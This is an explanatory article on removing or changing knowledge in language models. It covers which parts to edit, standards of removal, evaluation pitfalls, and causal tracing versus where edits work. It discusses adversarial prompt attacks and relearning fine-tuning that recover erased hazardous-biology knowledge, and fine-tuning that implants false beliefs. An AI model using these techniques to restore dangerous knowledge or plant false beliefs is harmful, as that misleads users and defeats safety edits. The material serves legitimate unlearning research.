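# Choosing which part of a language model to edit when removing or changing what it knows

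## The parts of a language model that can be edited

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. What the model can recite, explain or do depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. Developers sometimes want to remove part of what a model knows, such as a private person's address, the text of a copyrighted novel or the steps for making a pathogen. Training a new model without the offending text is expensive, so researchers change the weights of the finished one. They call this unlearning, concept erasure or model editing, depending on what they change and why. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) define the goal as a lasting change to the weights that reduces the model's accuracy on questions about the target to chance, leaves its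 other knowledge alone, and withstands attempts to restore the target knowledge.

A unit of intervention, or unit, is the kind of part that an edit may change. Published methods use five units: single neurons, attention heads, features from a learned dictionary, low-rank directions in the weights, and whole layers. Neurons, heads and layers are parts of the architecture, so anyone with the model's files can list them. Dictionary features and low-rank directions must be computed from the model's activity or weights, and different computations produce different features and directions.

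### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block (also called an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron). The model first turns each token into a vector called its embedding. This is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every block reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that the stream does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the earlier blocks have added. What a block adds stays there unless a later block adds its negative. After the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding) converts the stream into a score for each possible next token.

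Each block only adds to the vector it receives, so the final vector is a sum of separate contributions from the embedding, each attention head and each neuron. Editing relies on this because removing one contribution leaves the others unchanged, at least at the point of the edit.

Altering the stream also changes the contributions of later blocks, because they read from it. A normalization step before each block divides the stream by a measure of its overall size, so removing a large contribution changes the scale of everything that remains.

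A token's embedding starts the sum, but Elhage and colleagues note that it also has a direct path to the output, past every layer, which helps the model predict "Obama" after "Barack". Suslik and colleagues argue that erasure methods have gone wrong partly because they don't edit the embeddings.

### Neurons

A feed-forward block works on one token position at a time. In the notation of Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, a standard block turns the stream x into

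x + W₂ σ(W₁ LN(x)),

where LN is the normalization step, W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices, and σ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each number separately. The hidden units between the two matrices are the MLP neurons. Neuron i has a row of input weights wᵢ in W₁ and a column vᵢ in W₂, its output vector. The block computes the neuron's activation, aᵢ = σ(wᵢ · LN(x)), which is large when the stream matches the pattern in wᵢ. Then it adds

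a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

to the stream. So each neuron contributes one number times one fixed vector. The text decides how much of vᵢ goes in, and it has no say over the direction. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, accordingly describe a neuron as a steering vector (a vector that researchers add to the stream to push the model's behavior one way) with a gate that depends on context. In some models the activation can also be strongly negative, in which case the neuron adds its vector with a minus sign.

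*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) gave this structure its usual interpretation, in which the input weights act as keys that match patterns in the text and the output vectors are the values that a match retrieves. This interpretation is the main reason so many attempts to delete knowledge target feed-forward blocks. Another reason is their size, which Knittel and Pfister put at about two thirds of a typical model's weights. A block usually has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

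The same arithmetic shows how an edit spreads. An earlier neuron contributes to a later neuron's input in proportion to the dot product of the earlier neuron's output vector and the later neuron's input weights. Knittel and Pfister found that most of these dot products are close to zero. In GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5, they could replace most of a neuron's inputs with their average values and still get nearly the same activation. Deleting one neuron should therefore strongly affect a limited set of later neurons and barely affect the rest, but the strongly affected neurons may be unrelated to the concept the editor meant to change.

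### Attention heads

Attention heads move information between token positions, which feed-forward blocks cannot do. A head first computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, called its attention pattern. It then multiplies the stream vector at each of those positions by a matrix W_V, averages the results according to the pattern, multiplies the average by a matrix W_O, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues stress that separate weight matrices determine which positions a head attends to and what it copies from them. Someone editing a head can therefore change either.

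Attention heads in the same layer run in parallel and each adds its own result, so an editor can delete one without changing the others' weights. A head usually works in a space of 64 or 128 dimensions, so it passes on up to 128 independent numbers, while a neuron passes on one. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the parts that researchers intervene on, concludes that heads almost always have several functions. It also reports that other heads sometimes compensate for a deleted one, which complicates deletion.

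### Features from a learned dictionary

A polysemantic neuron is a neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so some of the features' directions must overlap. An edit along one feature's direction also changes the features whose directions overlap with it.

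People often run the two ideas together, and for editing the difference matters. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a simple case. Put two features on the axes of two neurons, one each, and rotate both by 45 degrees. Now each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. Yet the features are still at right angles, nothing overlaps, and an editor who knew the two directions could remove one feature without touching the other. An editor restricted to deleting neurons could not. (How mixed neurons in large models really are is in dispute: Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argued in October 2026 that researchers had misread the classic evidence, and inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, answered that larger models use more neurons per token.)

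Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by researchers from many laboratories, state flatly that networks do not naturally decompose into neurons, heads or layers. If so, the better units have to come from somewhere else, and a learned dictionary is the leading candidate. The assumption behind it is that an activation vector x is roughly a sum of a few feature directions out of a long list:

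x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction of length one, and each fᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present. Most of the fᵢ are zero for any given token. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that learns these directions. Its encoder computes the fᵢ from x, its decoder rebuilds x from them, and training penalizes poor reconstruction and the use of many features at once. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors from a block with 512 neurons.

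Matrix factorization is another way to get a dictionary. Suslik and colleagues stack the embeddings of many tokens into one matrix and approximate it by a product of two matrices. One contains directions shared across tokens, and the other contains each token's coefficient for each direction. For every direction, they keep only the largest 1% of coefficients. To erase a concept, they subtract its directions from each token's embedding in proportion to that token's remaining coefficients.

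The dictionary of features learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the model from outside and is not stored in the model's files. Shi and colleagues list ways the dictionary can go wrong, including features that split into several when it gets bigger and directions that change when the training is repeated. Subtracting a feature while the model runs leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run the model without the subtraction. A lasting edit has to translate the feature's direction into a change to the weights.

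### Rank, and how the units overlap

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its outputs can take. A rank-one matrix is a column vector u times a row vector r. Given an input x, it returns the number r · x times u, so its output depends only on how strongly x matches the pattern r and always lies along u. A low-rank edit adds one or a few rank-one matrices to a weight matrix.

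Deleting a neuron and deleting a feature direction are both rank-one changes to the output matrix W₂. This matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces, one for each neuron, in which the column is the neuron's output vector and the row picks out its activation. Deleting a neuron subtracts its piece. Directional ablation deletes a feature direction d from everything W₂ writes by replacing W₂ with W₂ − d(dᵀW₂), where the row dᵀW₂ lists how much of d each neuron writes. An editor can apply the same operation to the input matrix W₁, replacing it with W₁ − (W₁d)dᵀ. The stream then still carries d, but the block no longer responds to it.

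Deleting a head subtracts a piece whose rank is at most the width of the head, a limit that doesn't apply to deleting a layer. As an example of scale, a model might have 50 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, with 16,384 neurons and 32 heads of 128 dimensions in each layer.

| Unit | Candidates in this model | Rank of the change when an editor deletes one |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neuron | 819,200 | 1 |
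| Dictionary feature | as many as the dictionary's maker chose | 1 in each matrix |
| Low-rank weight direction | unlimited | the editor's choice, often 1 |
| Attention head | 1,600 | up to 128 |
| Layer | 50 | up to 4,096 in each matrix |

The three edits with a one in the table's last column make changes of the same size, but they differ in how much the editor can choose. When an editor deletes a neuron, training has already fixed both the row and the column of the piece removed. When an editor deletes a feature, the column comes from the dictionary and the row comes from the model's own weights. With an unrestricted rank-one edit, the editor chooses both.

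Mueller and colleagues observe that an editor can try every layer or head one by one, and in principle every neuron. There are infinitely many directions, however, and finding a useful one takes labeled data, an extra trained network or a lot of manual work. They recommend layers mainly as a place to start looking, because a layer contains so many features that intervening on all of it often has side effects unrelated to the target.

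### A worked example

A simplified block with two neurons, a two-dimensional output and no normalization can show why the choice of unit to edit matters. Neuron 1 writes (1, 0) and neuron 2 writes (0, 1), each scaled by its activation. The concept to delete activates them at 0.6 and 0.8, so the block writes (0.6, 0.8). A concept to keep activates them at 1 and 0, so the block writes (1, 0). Both concepts use neuron 1, and their output vectors overlap quite heavily, since each has length one and their dot product is 0.6.

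Deleting neuron 2 removes only part of the target's output, even though the target uses that neuron more than neuron 1. The innocent concept does not use neuron 2, so its output is unchanged. The target's output shrinks to (0.6, 0), which has 36% of the original squared length, and a later neuron tuned to the target's old direction would still receive 36% of its old input. The remaining output points in the same direction as the innocent concept's, so later layers would process a mention of the target as a faint mention of the innocent concept.

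Deleting both neurons, which amounts to deleting the layer's feed-forward block, removes all of the target and all of the innocent concept.

Now use the target's direction as the unit and project it out of whatever the block writes. The target's output goes to zero. The innocent output has a component of 0.6 along the target's direction, and the projection subtracts it:

(1, 0) − 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48).

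The projection has shortened the non-target concept's output by a fifth and turned it by about 37 degrees. If that output had been at right angles to the target's, for instance at (0.8, −0.6), the projection would not have changed it, but deleting neuron 2 would have damaged it. Which of the two units does less damage when edited depends on where the concepts lie, and nobody can tell that from the architecture.

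A rank-one edit with both vectors free can do better on both counts, removing the target entirely while leaving the innocent concept exactly as it was. Keeping the innocent concept unchanged fixes the first column of the new output matrix at (1, 0). For the target to give zero, 0.6 times the first column plus 0.8 times the second must be zero, so the second column is (−0.75, 0). The new matrix therefore has rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 0). The edit has rank one because it changes only the output vector for neuron 2, which now cancels what neuron 1 writes whenever the target comes up.

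The edit appears to work for the first two concepts, but it damages a third, which activates only neuron 2. That concept's output was (0, 1) before the edit and is now (−0.75, 0), which points in the opposite direction from the innocent concept's output and is three quarters as long. The edit didn't preserve the third concept's output because the concept wasn't on the list of things to protect.

Every change to the output weights that meets the two demands does this same harm, whatever its rank. The third concept's activations, (0, 1), are 1.25 times the target's minus 0.75 times the innocent concept's. Because a matrix is linear, the outputs for those two concepts determine the output for the third. To avoid the harm, the editor would have to change the input weights, and so change when the neurons fire.

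| Edit | Target | Innocent concept | Unlisted concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Delete neuron 2 | (0.6, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Delete both neurons | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Project out the target's direction | (0, 0) | (0.64, −0.48) | (−0.48, 0.36) |
| Rank-one change that protects the innocent concept | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (−0.75, 0) |

Every edit in the table damages other concepts along with the target, and the unit being edited determines which ones. Deleting neurons damages the concepts that share those neurons, deleting a direction damages concepts whose directions overlap with it, and deleting a layer damages everything that passes through the layer. A free rank-one edit lets the editor protect any concepts he or she can name, but it damages others that nobody thought of. Published methods for rewriting a single fact solve the same kind of problem,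 using statistics of ordinary text instead of a list of named concepts.

Unrelated facts can share a neuron in real models. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the last of the four Gospels. Switching off this neuron to make the model worse at naming hacking tools would also remove some of its knowledge of the New Testament.

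The example exaggerates how much concepts overlap, because it fits three of them into two dimensions, while a real stream has thousands. Shi and colleagues show that when d directions of length one share m dimensions, the squared overlaps over all ordered pairs add up to at least d(d − m)/m. Suppose a stream of 4,096 dimensions holds ten times as many features, each of length one. Projecting out an average feature then removes a total squared length of at least nine from the others. Spread evenly over some 41,000 features, that is a loss of about 0.02% each, which would hardly be noticeable.

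Some concepts may overlap more than others. Suslik and colleagues expect the embeddings of related tokens such as "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand" to share features, and their method relies on this. If related concepts share directions, deleting one would mostly damage what the model knows about the others, such as other fantasy novels when the target is Harry Potter, or ordinary virology when the target is a dangerous virus.

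## Deciding what must be gone, and how that will be tested

An editor has to decide what the model should lose before choosing which part of it to change. The target may be a fact, a concept or a capability. A fact is one link between two things, such as Lionel Messi and the club he plays for. A concept is everything the model knows about one subject, such as Harry Potter. A capability is something the model can do, or help a person do, such as making a virus more dangerous.

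Facts are the easiest to specify, because an editor can write one down in full. A topic is harder because its boundaries are unclear. Someone who wants to erase Harry Potter has to decide whether the actors in the films or the ordinary meaning of "wand" should go too. A capability is harder still, because it has no subject of its own. Much of the biology that would help someone build a weapon also helps people make vaccines. *RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) also cites an earlier observation that models can rebuild a removed capability from harmless fragments.

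Researchers mostly measure knowledge of hazardous biology with WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. The questions are a proxy for dangerous capability, so a model that can no longer answer them hasn't necessarily lost that capability.

### What has to change along with a fact

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, as in (Messi, team, Inter Miami). Changing the object should change other facts too. If Messi moves to a club abroad, his league and country of residence change, but his date of birth doesn't. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call these further changes ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Their benchmark, RippleEdits, contains 4,000 edits and checks each against six criteria.

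| Criterion | What should hold after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's siblings include Prince |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's |
| Compositionality II | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) include Carminowe |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
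| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person |

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the fact itself, and only questions whose answers the model had known beforehand. Even so, the three editing methods averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy. They nearly always handled aliases but did much worse on logical consequences, especially for famous subjects, about whom a model has more connected facts to update. After editing with ROME, which makes a rank-one change to a feed-forward matrix, GPT-J correctly answered 53.8% of the questions about logical consequences for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than any weight edit.

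Newer editing methods have not solved this. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on GPT-J, including ROME and three newer ones. On average, the edits changed 62.5% of the facts that should have changed and disturbed 64.7% of those that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit, which limits its changes to directions that don't affect a sample of other knowledge, disturbed the most, at 71.2%. Protecting a sample evidently did little for facts close to the edit. On the more recent Qwen2.5-7B, *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) reports RippleEdits scores of 0.17 for AlphaEdit and 0.15 for ROME, compared with 0.44 for a system that looks facts up and leaves the weights unchanged.

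Good tests of an edit's consequences are hard to write. Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, generated theirs automatically and found a gap of up to 24% between accuracy on edited facts and on their consequences. But one of their rules is that spouses share a nationality, which is often true but isn't implied by marriage. One sample question also describes Carl Sagan as having studied at Cornell, where he actually taught.

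*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested more distant consequences. The researchers implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They then asked for things like code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, and checked which temperature the answer fitted. AlphaEdit mostly failed this test. Fine-tuning on 40,000 generated documents that treated the fact as true often passed, though not for absurd facts such as gravity following an inverse cube law. For each fact, the researchers first wrote several paragraphs describing a world where it was true. Without that description, nobody could say what should follow from the fact, such as whether an inverse cube law of gravity would change the length of a year.

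Deleting a fact raises the opposite problem, because nothing replaces the old object. The related facts stay as they were, and some of them imply the deleted fact. If a model loses "Prince's sister is Tyka Nelson" but keeps "Tyka Nelson's brother is Prince", anyone can still recover the connection by asking who Tyka Nelson's brother is. The specification therefore has to include the facts that imply the target.

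### Four standards of removal

How thoroughly the knowledge must go depends on who might look for it and what they can do to the model.

| Standard | What the edited model must satisfy | Who it guards against | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | It does not state the knowledge when asked | Ordinary chat users | Open-ended questions |
| Recognition | It cannot produce or pick out the knowledge in any question format | Determined chat users | Multiple choice, rewording, adversarial prompts |
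| Relearning | Short fine-tuning does not bring the knowledge back | Anyone who holds the weights or can fine-tune the model | Fine-tune on related text, then ask again |
| Never-trained | It behaves like a model that never saw the knowledge | Holders of the weights, and anyone checking that a deletion was complete | Comparison with such a model |

A model can meet the output standard and still recognize correct answers. Suslik and colleagues wrote an open-ended and a four-option version of each question. They edited Gemma-2-2B with RMU, a method that trains a model to scramble its internal activations on the target text. The edited model answered 7.3% of the open-ended questions correctly but 43.4% of the multiple-choice ones, where guessing would get 25% right.

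To apply the relearning standard, testers fine-tune the edited model on related material and ask about removed facts that the material doesn't contain. They don't train it on those facts directly, because any working model would learn them that way. If accuracy jumps, which can happen after a handful of examples, the edit probably suppressed the knowledge but left it in the weights.

The never-trained standard comes from exact unlearning, which is partly motivated by data-protection laws that give people a right to deletion. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, use "retain model" to mean a model trained from scratch on everything except the forget set. Building one for a large model costs about as much as the original training, and editing was supposed to avoid that expense. Researchers avoid it by using invented facts.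 The TOFU benchmark asks about 200 fictitious authors, so any model released before it can serve as the never-trained model for those questions.

A model never trained on the information still gets some questions about it right, by guessing or by deducing the answer from other things it learned. So an edited model meets the never-trained standard if it answers questions about the information no better than this comparison model does.

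### What to measure

Most evaluations of an edit use some version of these measures:

- Target accuracy is the share of questions about the target that the edited model answers correctly. With four options the goal is 25%. A score far below that is a bad sign, because a model that reliably avoids the right answer must still be able to identify it.
- Specificity is accuracy on similar topics that should survive, such as other fantasy novels after the removal of Harry Potter.
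- General ability is accuracy on broad tests, usually MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects.
- Fluency is how coherent the model's writing remains, including when a prompt concerns the target.
- Relearning accuracy is target accuracy after brief fine-tuning on related text.

Suslik and colleagues divide each of these measures except relearning accuracy by its value before the edit, invert target accuracy, and take the harmonic mean of the results. A harmonic mean is close to zero if any one component is, so a method that erases the target perfectly but ruins the model still scores poorly. They compute relearning accuracy only after choosing a method's final settings, so they do not tune any method to pass that test.

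In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) propose four criteria that overlap with these measures. Innocence means that the target knowledge is gone, which they test with multiple-choice questions and with probes, small classifiers trained to predict the answers from the model's internal activations. Seamlessness is fluency on prompts about the erased concept, and robustness is resistance to adversarial attacks. Their specificity criterion covers performance on standard benchmarks, so it mostly corresponds to general ability in the list above.

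Experiments with ELM show why one criterion is not enough. ELM fine-tunes a low-rank addition to the weights so that the model writes about the target as a novice would. Without the part of the training that preserves other knowledge, accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell to 24.3%, which by itself would suggest that the removal had fully succeeded. But accuracy on MMLU also fell, to 23.6%, so the model had lost nearly all its other knowledge too.

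Methods with similar accuracy scores can differ in how fluently the edited model writes. On Zephyr-7B, ELM cut WMDP-Bio accuracy from 64.4% to 29.7% and RMU cut it to 30.5%, and both kept MMLU accuracy within two points of the original. Gandikota and colleagues then had each edited model write about the erased topics and measured the text's perplexity, or how poorly a second language model predicts it. Perplexity was 6.0 for the original model, 10.9 after ELM and 24.8 after RMU. Repetitive text also gets a low score, so low perplexity doesn't prove that the writing is good. After RMU, Llama3-8B had a perplexity of 4.1, lower than the unedited model's 9.1, but its MMLU accuracy had dropped by 22 points.

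A single specificity score also depends on which neighbouring topics the tester picks. Rinberg and colleagues replace it with a curve. For every distance x from the target, they compute

R(x) = average of (accuracy before the edit − accuracy after it), over topics at distance x.

Rinberg and colleagues generated 352,961 questions around the topics in WMDP-Bio and tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct. They measured the distance between two topics by how far apart their Wikipedia articles lie in a text-embedding model. Accuracy fell most near the target and, for nearly all the methods, recovered further away. However, it fell much more on the original WMDP-Bio questions than on new questions about the closest topics. The researchers conclude that the methods suppress particular phrasings without removing the concept.

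That conclusion is right if the editor meant to remove a concept. If the editor meant to remove a capability, the same curve can count as a success, because the new questions come from ordinary encyclopedia articles and some of the surviving knowledge may be what the editor wanted to keep.

### How tests can mislead

Feng and colleagues argue that many published tests of unlearning can't support the conclusions people draw from them. Their first complaint is that a test may supply the knowledge it then detects. An attack called Enhanced GCG searches for a 100-token string that, when placed before a question, makes an edited model answer correctly. Other researchers had used it to reach nearly 55% accuracy on WMDP-Bio. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry about 100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits. Spelling out the right option for 55% of some 1,300 questions takes about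 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, so the string could contain all of those answers.

To see whether this could happen in practice, they fine-tuned a small Llama model on the WMDP-Bio test questions until it overfitted to them, then optimized a string against that model using seven questions. When they put the string in front of the test questions and gave them to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Nobody had removed anything from this model, so the attack could not have recovered erased knowledge. It is less clear whether the string carried answers, because the search used only seven questions and the string might just have made a small model better at multiple-choice tests. Either way, a higher score after an attack doesn't prove that the edit left the knowledge in place.

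Results also depend on how the tester reads the model's answer. With Enhanced GCG, an edited model scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues took its most probable option letter as the answer, and 26.3% when they checked the text it wrote. These scores aren't quite comparable, because a letter is easier to guess than a written answer. How the answer is read can also change the ranking of methods. Feng and colleagues also tested negative preference optimization, which trains a model away from the target answers. Short optimized prompts made the resulting model choose the right option less often than the original did but write out the right answer more often, which a multiple-choice test alone would not have shown.

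The remaining problem is spurious cues. Feng and colleagues turned TOFU into 2,000 multiple-choice questions and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model older than the benchmark, on 100 to 500 of them. Its accuracy on the other questions rose significantly, even though these were about different invented people. Phi-1.5 may have learned clues in the wording of the options, or just how to answer this kind of question. In a relearning test on an edited model, the same improvement would have counted as returning knowledge.

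Feng and colleagues recommend that testers report results in several formats and limit how much information an attack may add. It would also help to give the same fine-tuning or prompt to a control model that never had the knowledge, and to count only the edited model's gains beyond the control's.

### What the standard rules out

The choice of standard rules out some edits. Subtracting a dictionary feature from the residual stream while the model runs may meet the output and recognition standards if the developer controls the computer. It cannot meet the relearning or never-trained standard, because anyone with the weights can run the model without the subtraction. A developer who plans to publish the weights therefore needs an edit that changes them, whichever unit it uses.

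## Finding where the knowledge sits, and whether that tells you where to edit

Most published editing methods begin with localization. They score a model's neurons, heads or layers by how much each matters to the target knowledge, then edit the ones with the highest scores. But several experiments have found that these scores are a poor guide to where an edit works best.

### Causal tracing

The best-known localization method is causal tracing, which Kevin Meng and colleagues used to justify the layers that ROME edits. It tests one fact at a time by damaging the model's input and then repairing one piece of the damage. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

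1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and the tester saves its internal state at every token position and layer. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. In the corrupted run, the tester adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. In the restored run, the tester repeats the corrupted run but overwrites the state at one position and layer with the saved clean one. The later layers then compute as usual.

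The score for that position and layer is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

score = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

If restoring one state raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.47, its score would be about 0.51. Repeating the third step for every state gives a grid of scores, where a high score means that restoring that state is enough to bring back the answer.

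Restoring a single layer has a small effect, so testers usually restore five or ten neighbouring layers at once, which makes it harder to tell which layer matters. Hase and colleagues found that the highest-scoring layer often shifts when the number of restored layers changes, mainly because the group gets cut off near the first and last layers. A claim that a fact sits in layer 5 therefore depends partly on how many layers the tester restored at once.

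Another method, zeroing, sets some states to zero during a clean run and measures how much the answer's probability falls. This tests whether a state is necessary for the answer, while causal tracing tests whether it is sufficient.

### Attribution scores and contrasts

Causal tracing is slow. The Space Needle prompt has nine tokens, so tracing it through a 28-layer model takes 252 restored runs. Attribution patching estimates all of those scores together from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the answer's probability changes as one activation changes, so multiplying it by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations gives an estimate of the effect of restoring that activation:

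score ≈ (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient

The estimate assumes that the effect stays proportional as the change gets bigger, which often isn't true of large changes.

The same reasoning works for weights. If g is the gradient of the model's loss on the forget set with respect to a weight w, setting w to zero changes that loss by roughly −w × g. Some methods therefore rank weights by the size of w × g, while others use the size of g alone. *SIMU* (2025) points out that researchers tested many gradient-based methods on models like BERT, which fill in missing words, and that few researchers have checked whether these methods work on models that generate text.

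A part that the model uses for all kinds of text will score highly for any target. An editor can filter out such parts by comparing the forget set with the retain set, for instance by subtracting a neuron's average activation on the retain set from its average on the forget set. The result depends heavily on the choice of retain set. If the forget set is a novel and the retain set is an encyclopedia, neurons that respond to dialogue will score highly even if they have nothing to do with the plot. A neuron can also be very active on a text without affecting the model's answer, so comparing activations gives weaker evidence than tracing.

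### The layer predicts success and the tracing score doesn't

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing predicts where an edit will work. They used GPT-J, which has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts from CounterFact, a collection of short prompts, each paired with a true answer and a false one. GPT-J completed all 652 correctly. For each fact, the researchers computed a tracing score for every layer and then used ROME to write in the false answer at each of nine layers separately. They measured success as the increase in the false answer's probability, divided by the largest increase possible.

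ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default because tracing scores, averaged over many facts, are highest in the early layers. But many individual facts had their highest scores in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing showed where to edit, ROME at layer 6 should have worked best on the facts with high scores there. It worked slightly worse on them (the correlation between score and edit success was −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

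The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in success each factor explained. The choice of layer explained 94.7% and the tracing score explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, so the tracing score added almost nothing.

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the variation probably comes from poor results at the last layer, which left little for tracing to explain. But tracing did no better where success varied more. Hase and colleagues also tried four other editing problems and three other methods: MEMIT, which spreads ROME's kind of change over five layers, and fine-tuning of one layer or five with a limit on how far each weight could move. The table gives the share of variation explained by the layer alone, and by the layer and the tracing score together.

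| Editing problem | ROME | Fine-tuning five layers |
|---|---|---|
| Write in a false answer | 94.7% → 94.8% | 77.5% → 77.7% |
| Write in the answer the model gives to the corrupted prompt | 29.4% → 31.0% | 75.1% → 75.2% |
| Erase the true answer | 85.7% → 85.8% | 69.8% → 70.0% |
| Strengthen the true answer | 88.0% → 88.0% | 42.4% → 43.6% |
| Force the true answer from the corrupted prompt | 42.2% → 42.5% | 63.4% → 66.6% |

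For erasure, the problem closest to unlearning, the tracing score added at most 0.3 percentage points with any of the four methods. The largest gain, 3.2 points, came from the task of making the model give the true answer to a corrupted prompt. That task copies the set-up of causal tracing and has little practical use.

GPT-J might spread most facts over so many layers that every edit hits part of them, so the researchers separately examined 74 facts whose tracing scores were high in only a few layers. For these facts, adding the tracing score raised the explained variation from 92.7% to 92.9%. Repeating the main experiment with GPT2-XL, with a second dataset and with zeroing instead of tracing led to the same conclusion.

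Hase and colleagues think causal tracing answers a different question from the editor's, but they don't conclude that it is wrong. Tracing shows which states carry information about a fact while the model runs, whereas the editor wants to know where a change would best alter what the model expresses. Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that it happens to be stored in some of them. They find this puzzling because reordering a transformer's layers badly damages it. They credit tracing with showing that feed-forward blocks matter most at the last token of the subject, which is where ROME works best.

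These scores all measure what the edited model outputs, not whether fine-tuning could recover the original fact, so the experiment tests localization against the weakest standard of removal.

### Editing where the model looks a fact up

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) tested localization against harder standards. They built on earlier research that divides factual recall into two stages, lookup and extraction. In the lookup stage, early feed-forward layers add information, such as an athlete's sport, to the residual stream at the athlete's name. In the extraction stage, later heads and feed-forward layers turn that information into an answer. Guo and colleagues argue that causal tracing and attribution patching favor the extraction stage because it affects the output most directly. An edit there would leave the fact in the residual stream, where a differently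 worded prompt might still retrieve it.

They worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. To find the lookup layers for 1,567 athletes in three sports, they trained probes to predict each athlete's sport from the model's activations, and picked the layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. These were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models. CounterFact has too many possible answers for probes, so there they first found the attention heads and feed-forward layers that directly changed the score of the right answer, and then the earlier feed-forward layers whose output most affected those heads and layers.

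The edits themselves were ordinary fine-tuning, restricted to the chosen parts. Some replaced the sports of 16 or 64 athletes with wrong ones, some replaced 16 or 64 CounterFact answers, and some removed a whole sport. These are the results of removing the sport of every basketball player:

| Parts edited | Target accuracy | Target accuracy, multiple choice | Other athletes | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
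| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 99.5% | 61.3% |
| Causal tracing's choice | 20.1% | 84.9% | 99.8% | 61.1% |
| Attribution patching's choice | 0% | 76.7% | 100% | 60.2% |
| Random parts | 95.2% | 82.2% | 98.0% | 61.2% |
| All feed-forward layers | 0% | 27.9% | 99.4% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0% | 19.6% | 98.5% | 59.5% |

The edit chosen by attribution patching looked perfect until the questions were changed to multiple choice, when most of the knowledge came back. Editing the lookup layers held up much better, with multiple-choice accuracy of 11%. But that is well below the 25% that guessing would give, and the right answer was "basketball" for every athlete in the forget set, so the model may partly have learned to avoid that word. The edits that gave each athlete a new sport are more convincing. In multiple-choice tests, models with edited lookup layers gave the new answer more often than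 models edited anywhere else, by a margin of more than 40%.

The random edit in the table barely removed anything, possibly because it trained too slowly. Guo and colleagues tuned the learning rate for three of their localizations but reused causal tracing's rate for the random parts. The comparison may therefore overstate how special the lookup layers are.

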